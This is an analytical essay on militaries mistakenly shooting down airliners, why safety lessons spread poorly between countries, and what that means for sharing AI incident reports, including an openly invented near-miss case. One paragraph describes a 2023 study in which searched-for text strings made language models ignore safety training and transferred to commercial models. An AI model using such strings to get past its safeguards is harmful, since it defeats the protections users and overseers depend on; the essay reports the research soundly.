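Two cases are evidence against the claim that states hide evidence to avoid paying compensation. The Soviet Union hid the flight recorders of KAL 007 although it faced little prospect of having to pay, and the victims' families ended up suing the airline. The United States published the Fogarty report while Iran was demanding that ICAO condemn the United States, and Iran's lawyers then used the report in their case. The Navy did have some protection, because American law bars lawsuits over combat activities.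 A US appeals court dismissed a case by victims' relatives on that ground in 1992.

The threat of prison for individuals may hinder inquiries more than compensation paid by states does. Stovold and colleagues say that criminal or judicial proceedings are the most common reason for delays in accident reports in general. They cite airline industry data showing that only 57% of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023 led to a published final report. The crew that fired on MH17 could face life sentences if prosecutors identified them, so they have a strong reason to stay silent. The Vincennes crew testified at length to a Navy inquiry, and nobody was disciplined. But the Navy could order its sailors to appear, a power Dutch prosecutors did not have over Russian soldiers, so this one case does not prove that immunity produces candor.

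### Does only legal pressure get facts released?

Prosecutors and judges in the MH17 case made public the intercepted calls, the photographs and the launcher's link to a Russian brigade, most of which a safety inquiry would have had no reason to pursue. They obtained this evidence without Russia's cooperation. Even after a Dutch court, the ICAO Council and the ECtHR ruled against it, Russia has still not said who was in the launcher or what they knew.

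Flight 8243 is a better example. In July 2025 Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said his government was preparing to go to international courts, and in October Putin acknowledged the two missiles. The legal threat may have helped, but Putin had other reasons to stop denying Russia's role. Relations between the countries had deteriorated badly, and Kazakhstan had already published its description of the holes in the plane.

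In other cases, states released facts without legal pressure. The United States published the Fogarty report nine months before Iran sued. Russia handed over the KAL 007 recordings in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, without a court order. Iran admitted shooting down PS752 before anyone filed a case, two days after Canada announced that its intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile. Evidence held by other countries seems to have done more than the law to force that admission, but it did not force Iran to explain what went wrong inside its air defenses.

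Courts may not need that explanation either. The ECtHR did not have to decide whether Russian soldiers or separatists fired at MH17, because it held Russia responsible for both. A court can also get the explanation wrong when the accused state does not defend the case. In May 2021 an Ontario judge ruled, in a suit that Iran did not defend, that the attack on PS752 had been intentional, and he later awarded the families of six victims C$107 million. In June 2021 the Canadian government's own team concluded that the attack had probably been a mistake.

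## Why the lessons did not travel

By 2024, several governments had published long accounts of how their own or other countries' crews had mistaken airliners for threats, yet a Russian crew still fired on Flight 8243. Flying has grown so much since the 1970s that another case could occur even if people had learned something from the earlier ones.

### How often it happens

The number of shootdowns depends on which kinds are included. CTV News' *W5 finds more than 2K civilians killed in airplane shootdowns* (2021) counted 50 shootdowns of civilian flights since the Second World War, with 2,127 deaths. That total includes cargo planes, deliberate attacks and insurgents' shoulder-fired missiles. A consultancy quoted by Carrier Management (2014) counted 19 attacks since 1967, the latest in January 1999, so it must have left out the Siberia Airlines disaster. AIN's *Trigger Happy* (2020) counted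 only fatal errors by military forces and found seven since 1973.

AIN's definition is the closest to the one used here, which is an organized air defense firing on an airliner by mistake. The table adds KAL 902 and Flight 8243 to AIN's list and omits a medical cargo flight that Ethiopian soldiers shot down over Somalia in May 2020. The flight figures come from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), and the rates are based on the assumption that each decade's middle year is typical.

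| Decade | Cases | Flights in the middle year | Cases per 100 million flights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1970s | 2 | 8.3 million | 2.4 |
| 1980s | 2 | 11.2 million | 1.8 |
| 1990s | 0 | 15.8 million | 0 |
| 2000s | 1 | 23.3 million | 0.4 |
| 2010s | 1 | 30.7 million | 0.3 |
| 2020s so far | 2 | 35.2 million | about 0.8 |

Eight cases are too few to establish a trend. At an average of 1.4 cases per decade, about one decade in four would have none by chance, so the lack of cases in the 1990s does not show that the rate had fallen. The two cases since 2020 are consistent with a true rate anywhere between one every 29 years and one a year.

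There is some evidence that the risk per flight has fallen. Four of the eight cases happened in the 1970s and 1980s, which had only about a sixth of the flights. If the risk per flight had stayed constant, the chance of at least four falling in those two decades would be only 3% to 4%. But a striking split is easy to find if you choose where to divide the decades after seeing the data. Airbus's flight counts also cover mainly Western-built jets, which makes the early rates look too high because many airliners at the time were Soviet-built.

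The list is probably incomplete too. In November 1988 Pakistani ground fire brought down an Afghan airliner that had strayed over the border, killing 30 people. Neither AIN's list nor a longer one, The Dupuy Institute's *Accidently Downing Airliners* (2020), includes that case. Near misses are even harder to count. In September 2025 soldiers at a Danish camp fired 43 shots at what they took for a drone. sUAS News' *They just shot at a plane* (2026) reports that a Danish broadcaster found evidence suggesting it may have been a passenger plane.

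Shootdowns come in clusters, so a quiet period can easily make the problem look solved. *Missiles Are Now Biggest Killer Of Fliers*, a news story published after the crash of Flight 8243, reported that shootdowns had killed more than 500 people since 2014, more than any other cause of death on commercial airliners. In the ten years before 2014, nobody had died in the shootdown of a scheduled airliner.

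### What the cases have in common

| Flight | Recent attack or alert | Open airspace | Broken link to command | No live civil flight data at the weapon | Error by the machine | Error in reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAL 007, 1983 | Earlier spy flights | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No, but an awkward design | Yes |
| Siberia Airlines 1812, 2001 | No, an exercise | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Missile switched targets | No sign |
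| MH17, 2014 | Yes | Yes, above 32,000 feet | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| PS752, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Wrong bearing, probably after a crew error | Probably |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Russia says so | Unknown |

Air defenses were on alert in five of the six cases, and the airspace was open to civilian flights in five. Both conditions make a mistake possible, but neither predicts one well, because both were also present for thousands of flights that landed safely, including others over eastern Ukraine and Tehran on the days of the shootdowns.

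Nobody has shown that software labeled the airliner a threat, or launched a missile by itself, in any of the six cases. The closest case is from 2001, when people launched an S-200 missile at a drone and it homed in on the wrong aircraft. Russia's claim of a malfunction in 2024 remains unproven. The clear cases of a computer misleading its crew are the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, neither of which involved an airliner.

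This count leaves out the launchers' operating modes. Bode and Watts, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), think the Buk that hit MH17 may have been in an automatic or semi-automatic mode. They think the Tor near Tehran was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. They also object to sorting cases into human and machine error, since the machine determines what the operator can see and how long there is to think. That is a fair objection to blaming operators, but it implies only that automation is a background condition in nearly every modern case, not that it caused them.

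### Accidents that nobody could foresee

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies make accidents unavoidable, or "normal". As Ding's *Machine Failing* summarizes the theory, these technologies are both complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, so a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Tight coupling calls for central control, while complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot, and no organization can fully have both. Militaries face the same dilemma when they decide who may give the order to fire.

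The theory explains the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 well. Ding reports that when several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false tracks of ballistic missiles. Under the new standby arrangement, a lesson from the first shootdown, an order to prepare then had the effect of an order to fire, which helped cause the second shootdown.

The Tornado is a poor fit because testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. MH17 fits even less well because a lone launcher in a field is hardly a tightly coupled system. Its crew may have needed more connections to other people.

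Researchers who study "high-reliability organizations" are more optimistic, because they have found that some, including the US Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, run dangerous technology with very few accidents. These organizations defer to whoever knows most, study their failures, and move authority up or down as needed. By this theory, lessons don't spread because most air defenses lack these habits.

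The Gettysburg does not fit this view well, because the cruiser was escorting an aircraft carrier, and its crew failed to defer to expertise, a practice carriers are known for. High-reliability researchers also value experienced operators who can work around procedures, but this can backfire. The captain of the Navy destroyer John S. McCain had grown used to running the navigation system in its backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards. In 2017 the ship hit a tanker, and ten sailors died.

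A carrier's crew also gets far more practice, because it launches and recovers aircraft every day and sees at once when something goes wrong. An air defense crew may never meet an unidentified airliner during an alert, so it has to learn from simulations or other people's mistakes. Ding adds that the operations studied were mostly outside combat, where crews did not have to weigh safety against the need to shoot first.

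### Users who arrive too late

Ding's own theory is that the cause lies years earlier, in how militaries buy software. Under the "waterfall" method, a contractor writes down the requirements, designs the system, builds it and tests it, in that order. The system's operators have little say until the tests, when changes are slow and expensive. As a result, displays are awkward, some hazards go undiscovered, and others are known but not corrected. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70% to 90% of the decisions that mattered for safety were made at the concept stage.

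The Patriot system provides the best evidence. Hawley told Ding that an early control panel was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings", but the Army had already paid for it and fielded it anyway. In 1991 a Patriot failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia, because a timing error grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

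As a contrast, Ding describes flight-planning software that an Air Force unit called Kessel Run developed with constant feedback from users. When it began to fail during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the team fixed it within 12 hours. That is encouraging, but the software did not have to tell friends from enemies.

The theory helps explain why a lesson can reach a system's crews without changing the system. An inquiry comes after the weapon is in service, when retraining people is much easier than redesigning displays. But Ding studied only American cases. Software played no part in the Soviet commanders' mistake in 1983, and nobody has published an account of how the Tor was developed. The theory also cannot explain why the Army shortened Patriot training in the 1990s, a decision separate from how it bought the software.

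### Secrecy and exported weapons

Militaries hide details of their air defenses because an enemy could use them. This secrecy may have contributed to the Siberia Airlines disaster. The Dupuy Institute lists an Aeroflot Tu-104 that a Soviet missile destroyed in 1962, killing 84 people. By unofficial accounts, the missile had gone astray during an exercise. If so, Ukraine's forces repeated a Soviet accident 39 years later. They had inherited their missiles and many of their officers from the Soviet military, but Soviet officials had never published an account of the 1962 accident.

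Secrecy explains much less about the cases after 1988. The Fogarty report was public, the Army's own tests had revealed Patriot's faults, and another office of Iran's military had the information that the crew near Tehran may have lacked.

Weapons can also spread further than the training and data links they need. Bode and Watts note that at least 89 militaries use air defenses with automated features. Iran ordered 29 Tor-M1 launchers from Russia in 2005, and at least ten countries have operated exported or inherited versions of the Buk. Both launchers can work alone, which helps them survive in a war but also lets a buyer or a hurried crew use them without a wider picture of air traffic. Older Buks may also be poor at recognizing civil aircraft because their designers planned for a war against NATO.

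PS752 is the clearest example of this problem, though even there Iran had built the coordination center that should have supplied the missing information. The explanation does not fit the other cases. The Vincennes and the Gettysburg were American ships with American weapons and some of the best data links of their time. The launcher that hit MH17 came from a Russian brigade, and Russian air defenses hit Flight 8243. Selling launchers only with their command posts would be sensible, but it would have prevented few of these shootdowns.

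### When holding fire looks worse

The crew of the Stark watched an Iraqi fighter for about an hour without firing before it attacked them, and the Navy then loosened its rules for opening fire. After the crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down an airliner, Fogarty recommended no change to those rules. Crowe told Congress that a captain's "first responsibility was to the safety of his ship and his crew". Any officer in the Gulf could see that the Navy minded failing to fire on an attacker more than shooting down an airliner by mistake.

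The Soviet commanders of 1983 are a counterexample, at least with regard to their country's safety, because letting a spy plane leave would have done little harm. They may have feared for their careers, but the record does not establish that. The US Air Force did tighten its rules in 2003, restricting Patriot crews after the second shootdown.

The contrast between 1988 and 2003 suggests that a military's response to a mistaken shootdown depends on who was killed. The victims in 2003 belonged to the forces that made the rules or to an ally, while the passengers of Iran Air 655 were foreigners with no influence over the Navy. Two cases cannot prove this, and the restriction was also less risky in 2003, when Iraq posed little threat from the air. But the contrast is consistent with militaries leaving foreign passengers out when they calculate friendly-fire losses.

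### Reforms for airlines

After each airliner disaster, the international response went mostly through ICAO, which can only advise militaries. AIN's article follows the same pattern, blaming poorly trained soldiers and weak communication between militaries and air traffic control but advising airlines to do better risk assessments.

The aviation industry also does not learn from shootdowns the way it learns from accidents. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, told CTV News that it leaves MH17 and PS752 out of its accident statistics because each was a "deliberate act". Airbus excludes military actions too. ICAO told CTV that civil aviation was no more responsible for these deaths than police officers are for the crimes they investigate, and that military planning was "inherently secretive".

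This explains why airlines have learned more than air defenses have, but not why militaries, which exchange officers and train together, have taught one another so little. Some civil advice was also useful to militaries. Iran's military, for example, adopted much of what ICAO recommended in 1990.

### How far the lessons went

One might expect lessons to spread easily within a single armed service and hardly at all between enemies. The table applies the three tests of lesson transfer to the best-documented examples.

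| Distance | Example | Known? | Adopted? | Held in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a service | US Navy, 1988 to 2024 | Yes | Partly | Not aboard the Gettysburg |
| Within a service | US Army Patriot units after 2003 | Yes | Partly | Unclear; similar mistakes in software tests |
| Between services | US Navy to US Army, 1988 to 2003 | In outline | Little sign of it | No |
| Between allies | United States to Australia | Yes, in detail | Unclear | Untested |
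| Between rivals | United States to Iran, 1988 to 2020 | Yes, in detail | Partly | No |

Iran learned more from the Vincennes shootdown than the US Army appears to have, even though the Army and the ship belonged to the same military. This may be because Iranians were the victims and because ICAO, to which both countries belonged, had turned the lesson into general advice. Russia's military, by contrast, can hardly teach an official lesson from MH17 while its government denies that a Russian launcher was there.

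Australia offers the best evidence of a country learning from another's errors without first having an accident of its own. In 2017, the Royal Australian Air Force published Maclean's *Shoot, don't shoot*, a study of how to avoid catastrophic errors in deciding whether to fire, which examined both the Stark and the Vincennes. In a passage quoted by Bode and Watts, Maclean advised crews to give no weight to an unanswered radio warning, since an airliner and an attacker might both fail to reply.

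An undated essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, also draws ten lessons from two foreign cases, the Vincennes and PS752, for the regiment that was about to receive NASAMS, a new surface-to-air missile system. The essay recommends that operators know who may change the system's operating mode and why, and that they practice with both too much information, as on the Vincennes, and too little, as near Tehran. Its other proposals include a single air picture shared by all units, liaison officers, air routes shown to every unit, and time for a person to check the result in every mode, including the automatic one.

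This is how learning from a foreign accident should work, since the regiment could still act on the advice before its habits had formed. But the essay was not an order, so it shows only that the lesson was known. It also changed part of the lesson, because it suggests that an automatic mode might have recognized both airliners as friendly. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and by one account that Bode and Watts cite, a Tor in automatic mode targets everything it does not recognize as friendly. An airliner has no military IFF, so automatic fire could have made things worse. A regiment that accepted the essay's suggestion would trust its new system more because of the two accidents, though neither gave it a reason to.

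Efforts to stop fighters from shooting down stray airliners may have succeeded. According to the Dupuy Institute, aircraft were responsible for 12 of 16 shootdowns between 1938 and 1983, but only two of 20 between 1985 and 2020, when surface-to-air missiles accounted for 14. None of the cases counted here since KAL 007 involved a fighter. ICAO's signals and Article 3 bis were best suited to fighter pilots, so one would expect them to work in such encounters. But the treaty does not explain the whole decline, because satellite navigation also made straying rarer and the Cold War ended.

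### Unknown, or known and not applied

Some crews lacked information they needed. The Black Hawk crews in 1994 did not know they should change their transponder code at the Iraqi border. Ukraine's missile crews in 2001 may never have heard of the Aeroflot disaster. In such cases, a better briefing or a published report could have saved lives.

More often, somebody in the organization already knew about the problem. Hawley had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode, the Gettysburg's strike group had been working with unreliable equipment for weeks, and Iran's military knew its alert endangered airliners, since it was making each flight wait for clearance.

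Not all of these organizations were careless. Correcting Patriot would have meant spending money and time on a weapon that seemed to be working. The losses from closing Tehran's airport were certain, while a shootdown was only possible. Organizations facing such a choice put off preventing a rare accident year after year, until it happens. Investigators then report something that part of the organization already knew, and the next military to read the report must weigh its own certain losses against an accident that may never happen.

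Knowledge of the lessons crossed borders fairly well, even between enemies, but militaries adopted them only in part and tended to favor training and advice over equipment. Adopted lessons about identifying aircraft usually failed when an emergency tested them. This record probably overstates the failures, because a crew that recognizes an airliner in time and holds fire rarely prompts an inquiry. The British and American investigators of 2003 could at least compare their findings, but most crews had nobody outside their own military who could ask whether the last correction had been made.

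## Sharing AI safety lessons between countries

Some researchers and officials want countries to tell one another about AI failures, so that each can learn from the others' as well as its own. The argument from air defense to AI has three premises: that similar failures will happen in several countries, that knowing about one would prevent some of the others, and that states can share this knowledge without losing an advantage over their rivals.

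### Do AI failures repeat across borders?

Air defense crews in several countries made similar mistakes with very different equipment, because they all had to find a few attackers among many harmless aircraft in little time. AI software that sorts radar tracks would have the same task. Developers in any country would also have few recordings of real attacks to train it on, and even fewer that include airliners flying nearby.

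Separately built AI systems can also share weaknesses that have nothing to do with their task. In 2023, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere searched for strings of text that made open language models ignore their safety training. Many of these strings also worked on other companies' commercial models, whose inner workings the researchers could not see. But those chatbots were trained on much of the same public text, while militaries train targeting software partly on secret recordings, so two countries' systems may have less in common. Countries are therefore fairly likely to share mistakes that come from air traffic or from how people use a system, but it is less certain that they share faults inside a particular model.

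### Would a report prevent the next failure?

The air defense record is discouraging because militaries often knew about a problem but adopted only part of the remedy. Software has an advantage over training because a developer can send a correction to every copy, and the correction remains in place when experienced soldiers change jobs. But somebody still has to pay for, test and install it, and retraining a model to fix one error can introduce others.

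A report is more likely to lead to changes in other countries if it includes a test they can run on their own systems. An official who reads that a foreign system mislabeled an airliner can easily assume that their own country's system is better, but this is harder to believe after that system has failed the same test.

### Why airlines share and militaries mostly don't

Civil aviation is the usual model for sharing safety lessons. A few companies build most large airliners, so a fault discovered in one country probably exists in many others. Countries also share the risk, since their citizens may fly on one another's planes. Many countries protect people who report mistakes. In the United States, pilots and controllers can send reports to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days.

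| | Civil aviation | Military AI | Commercial AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common manufacturers | Yes | Mainly among allies and export customers | Yes, a few developers supply many countries |
| Reciprocal risk | Strong | Partial, since a rival's faulty weapon may kill outsiders or simply weaken the rival | Partial, since a fault spreads with the product but may help competitors |
| Protected reporting | Strong in many countries | Some, within a single military | Weak, since companies often report to a regulator that can fine them |

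Even these conditions do not guarantee success. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the American regulator sent a warning to every country that used the plane. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, with a similar fault in its flight controls. The warning had reached the right people quickly, but it only contained instructions for pilots on responding to the fault, and the faulty software stayed in the planes.

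Commercial AI resembles civil aviation more than military AI does. A company that runs its model on its own computers can correct it for every customer at once, which no aircraft maker can do with a fleet. The company loses that ability if it lets others download the model. Militaries have the strongest reasons not to share. The US military promises confidentiality to witnesses in its safety investigations of aircraft accidents, and it does not share what they say with outsiders.

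States can safely share information about some identification errors but not others. An enemy gains little from learning that software mistakes airliners for missiles, although it might exploit the fault to make a battery waste missiles. It gains much more if the software mistakes bombers for airliners, because it then knows how to get a bomber through. Britain disclosed an error of the safer kind in 2004, when it published the causes of the Tornado shootdown, including the Patriot's overly broad criteria for recognizing missiles. Its American ally was still using the system at the time.

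### Reporting systems for civilian AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has designed a common form for reporting AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items, selected from 88 candidates. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, details of the person reporting, the AI system's role, the severity, and the type of harm. The system's role can be recorded as "overreliance", which covers automation bias. The form also accepts hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm, including near misses.

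Governments can use the form for voluntary or compulsory reporting, but the OECD does not require anyone to report. The system's name and version, its degree of autonomy and the steps to reproduce the incident are all optional, so a country could receive a complete report and still not know whether its own software might have the same fault. "National defense and border security" is only one option in a list of critical services, and any sharing is subject to security laws.

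The European Union has gone further and made some reporting compulsory. Under its AI Act of 2024, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. But a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Regulators will probably receive few reports on high-risk systems before the rules take effect.

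The same amendment gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office will also receive some of the serious-incident reports, which should make it easier to notice the same fault in several countries. Countries outside the EU have no right to see these reports. European regulators may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement, but they don't have to.

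The EU AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It would not cover a military targeting aid that misidentified an airliner as a missile, even if the error killed people.

### Declarations on military AI

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing governments promise to train the people who use military AI, to test it throughout its life, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These promises would have been relevant to the Patriot crews of 2003. But the declaration is not binding, and it does not commit governments to tell one another when a system fails.

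The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits have produced similar documents. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final text, and the United States and China did not.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is easy to state and reveals nothing about either country's technology. Neither meeting produced a public arrangement for exchanging incident reports.

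### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and any of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block a decision. On September 4, 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. The group's chair called it "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. But Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

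The experts described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, and kill, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". An aid that only labels tracks for a crew seems to fall outside this description. But according to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates just before the report's adoption that a system's capabilities matter, not its designers' intentions. On that reading, a Patriot could count as an autonomous weapon even when its crew has turned off automatic fire.

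Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the description may reach even further. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which would have left out, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The final wording covers components "operating together". In a modern network, any of several sensors may supply the data for a shot, so the components that make up the weapon can change from one shot to the next. Whether the description covers a targeting aid may therefore depend on what it is connected to.

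The drafts dealt with failures mainly inside each state. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft from that December, required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might violate the law of war. It also encouraged states to exchange practices, but only voluntarily and only about legal reviews of new weapons. An honest misidentification might not violate the law of war, so a military could follow the reporting rule without having to report one, even internally.

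The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) praised a requirement in the July 2026 draft that the operation of these weapons be traceable and explainable. This requirement would help countries share safety lessons, because a military cannot tell others what caused a failure if the evidence was never recorded, as with the spoken reports aboard the Vincennes.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also recommended that a treaty add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Neither would do much to prevent misidentification, because software that mistakes an airliner for a bomber would treat it as a permitted target. The ICRC did not ask for an exchange of incident reports.

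Some governments were already worried about having to share too much. Turkey joined the consensus but put on record that nobody should read the report as requiring states to hand over proprietary technology, source code or training data.

In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 nations supported the proposal, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

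*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" or a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the final text is consistent with this account. After a night of redrafting, governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it will be binding.

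This failure matters less for sharing safety lessons than for banning weapons, because militaries can exchange reports without a treaty, as the British and American militaries did in 2003. But two more years of talks about which weapons to restrict give governments little reason to discuss what they should tell one another when a weapon goes wrong.

### Proposals for rivals

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems. They modeled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and dangerous maneuvers between their ships and aircraft. The 1972 agreement set rules for how ships and aircraft should behave near each other. The two navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review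 how the rules were working.

Both navies could follow those rules without explaining how their equipment worked, because each could see what the other's ships did. The agreement is therefore a good model for drones and uncrewed ships that meet a rival's forces. It is a weaker model for targeting aids, because their errors appear on a screen the rival cannot see. A similar agreement might give a government a way to tell a rival that a drone's attack was a mistake, and so prevent a war, but it would not require the government to explain the cause. It also would not cover accidents like the Tornado shootdown, in which no rival was present.

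In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding studied an older case of helping rivals, the sharing of nuclear safety technology. American nuclear weapons have permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from setting off the weapon. In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about the idea because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. They turned down a Chinese request for help with such locks in the 1990s. After 2001, they gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its weapons, but not the locks.

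Ding argues that the technology affects how much rivals can share. Officials can explain the principle of a simple lock to each other in a conversation. A complicated system requires practical knowledge that engineers pass on by working together, which they can do only if their governments trust them not to reveal too much.

Some AI safety lessons would therefore be easier to share than others. A country could tell a rival to check what its software does when airliners stop broadcasting their position as easily as it could pass on the idea of a lock. Helping the rival's engineers find out why their model fails that check would be harder, because it would involve the rival's data, sensors and perhaps weapons. The superpowers also had an unusually strong reason to help each other with nuclear safety, because a single Soviet accident could have killed millions of Americans. A faulty Russian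 or Iranian air defense system mostly threatens people on passing aircraft, which gives rivals less reason to help fix it.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, assesses possible areas of cooperation by whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. The researchers conclude that rivals could probably cooperate on shared protocols and on verification, which means checking whether another party is keeping its promises about AI.

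By these criteria, a common format for incident reports looks fairly safe, because it is a protocol and contains no information about actual incidents. The contents of each report would need to be checked separately. Verification would be useful later, if a government claimed to have fixed a fault and others wanted proof, but inspecting a weapon's software is much harder than agreeing on a format.

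### Safer weapons and empty reports

Better information could make commanders too confident. If they believe other countries' reports have exposed the worst faults in a targeting aid, they may use it where they would once have left it off, or have fewer people check it. The Australian Army essay on the Vincennes and PS752 shootdowns suggested that an automatic mode might have saved both airliners, which shows that readers can take false comfort from an account of a failure.

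This objection is weaker when the weapon is already in service and the fault endangers airliners, because passengers benefit from a correction whoever owns the missiles. It is stronger for weapons that a military has not yet dared to use. Reports could discourage overconfidence by including how often a corrected system still fails, but militaries have good reason to keep that number secret.

Without enforcement, governments may also share very little. ICAO's conflict-zone website shut down after postings dwindled, and no one could have made governments contribute. A formal duty to report would not solve this by itself, since outsiders can see a destroyed airliner but not a wrong label that a crew corrected in time. A government could also meet a reporting quota with trivial incidents. Heavy penalties might even reduce reporting, because people who know about a near miss would have more reason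 to keep quiet.

Countries that use the same system have a better incentive to share reports than any penalty would provide. Each wants the others' reports and could lose access to them by withholding its own. Rivals with different systems have no such exchange to preserve, so they are likely to share only what would do them almost no harm.

### A near miss with an AI targeting aid

Suppose a military has a missile battery guarding an airport against attack drones, and an AI aid labels tracks for the crew. This case and its figures are invented. One night, while someone is jamming satellite navigation, the aid labels a propeller-driven airliner on its final approach as a drone. The crew is about to fire when an air traffic controller calls and identifies the flight.

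The investigators find that the developers trained the aid on recordings in which 95% of drones, but only 1% of airliners, were not broadcasting a position. The aid therefore multiplied the odds of a drone by 95 when a broadcast was missing. During jamming, 80% of airliners lose their broadcast, so the correct multiplier is about 1.2. If there is one drone for every 20 airliners, and the track's low speed doubles the odds, the aid puts the chance of a drone at about 90%, when it should be about 11%. The Gettysburg's crew also put too much weight on a missing IFF reply, but here the error is in the software.

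| Part of the report | What the military could share | What it would probably withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An airliner labeled as a drone; a controller's call stopped the launch | The date, place and unit |
| System | It labels tracks, and a person approves each launch | The range and number of its sensors |
| Conditions | Jamming; a slow, low aircraft near a runway | Who was jamming, and on what frequencies |
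| Cause | Too much weight on a missing broadcast; few training recordings made during jamming | The model, the training data and the full list of clues |
| Crew | The screen showed a label without reasons, and nobody knew how much it depended on the broadcast | Names and rules of engagement |
| Correction | Ignore a missing broadcast during jamming | How often the corrected aid still fails |
| Test | Delete the broadcasts from recorded airline flights and count the hostile labels | The military's own results |

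The rest of the report would still help a country whose aid has nothing in common with this one. Its engineers could run the test on their own software with recordings of their own air traffic. If the software labeled many more airliners hostile once the broadcasts were removed, they would have found the same fault without seeing any of the withheld material. The crew's part of the report would also help, since telling operators how much a label depends on one clue costs much less than new software.

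No existing channel would have required the military to send this report abroad. The OECD's form has room for nearly all of it, and the near miss would count as a hazard. However, the test would go in an optional field.

If countries share this lesson, an enemy could learn that the corrected aid gives less weight to a missing broadcast during jamming, and might jam before sending its drones. The harm would probably be small, because militaries already jam satellite navigation during drone raids and the aid could still use its other clues.

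Mistaking a threat for an airliner would be a much harder error to share. A report that a drone had passed safely by broadcasting an airliner's identity would show others how to attack, so no military would send it to a rival. Rivals would therefore exchange mostly reports of false alarms. A country that corrected its software using only those reports might make it slower to recognize real attackers, as the crew of the Stark had been. Its engineers could guard against this by testing the corrected software on recordings of real drones and checking how many more it missed than the old version.
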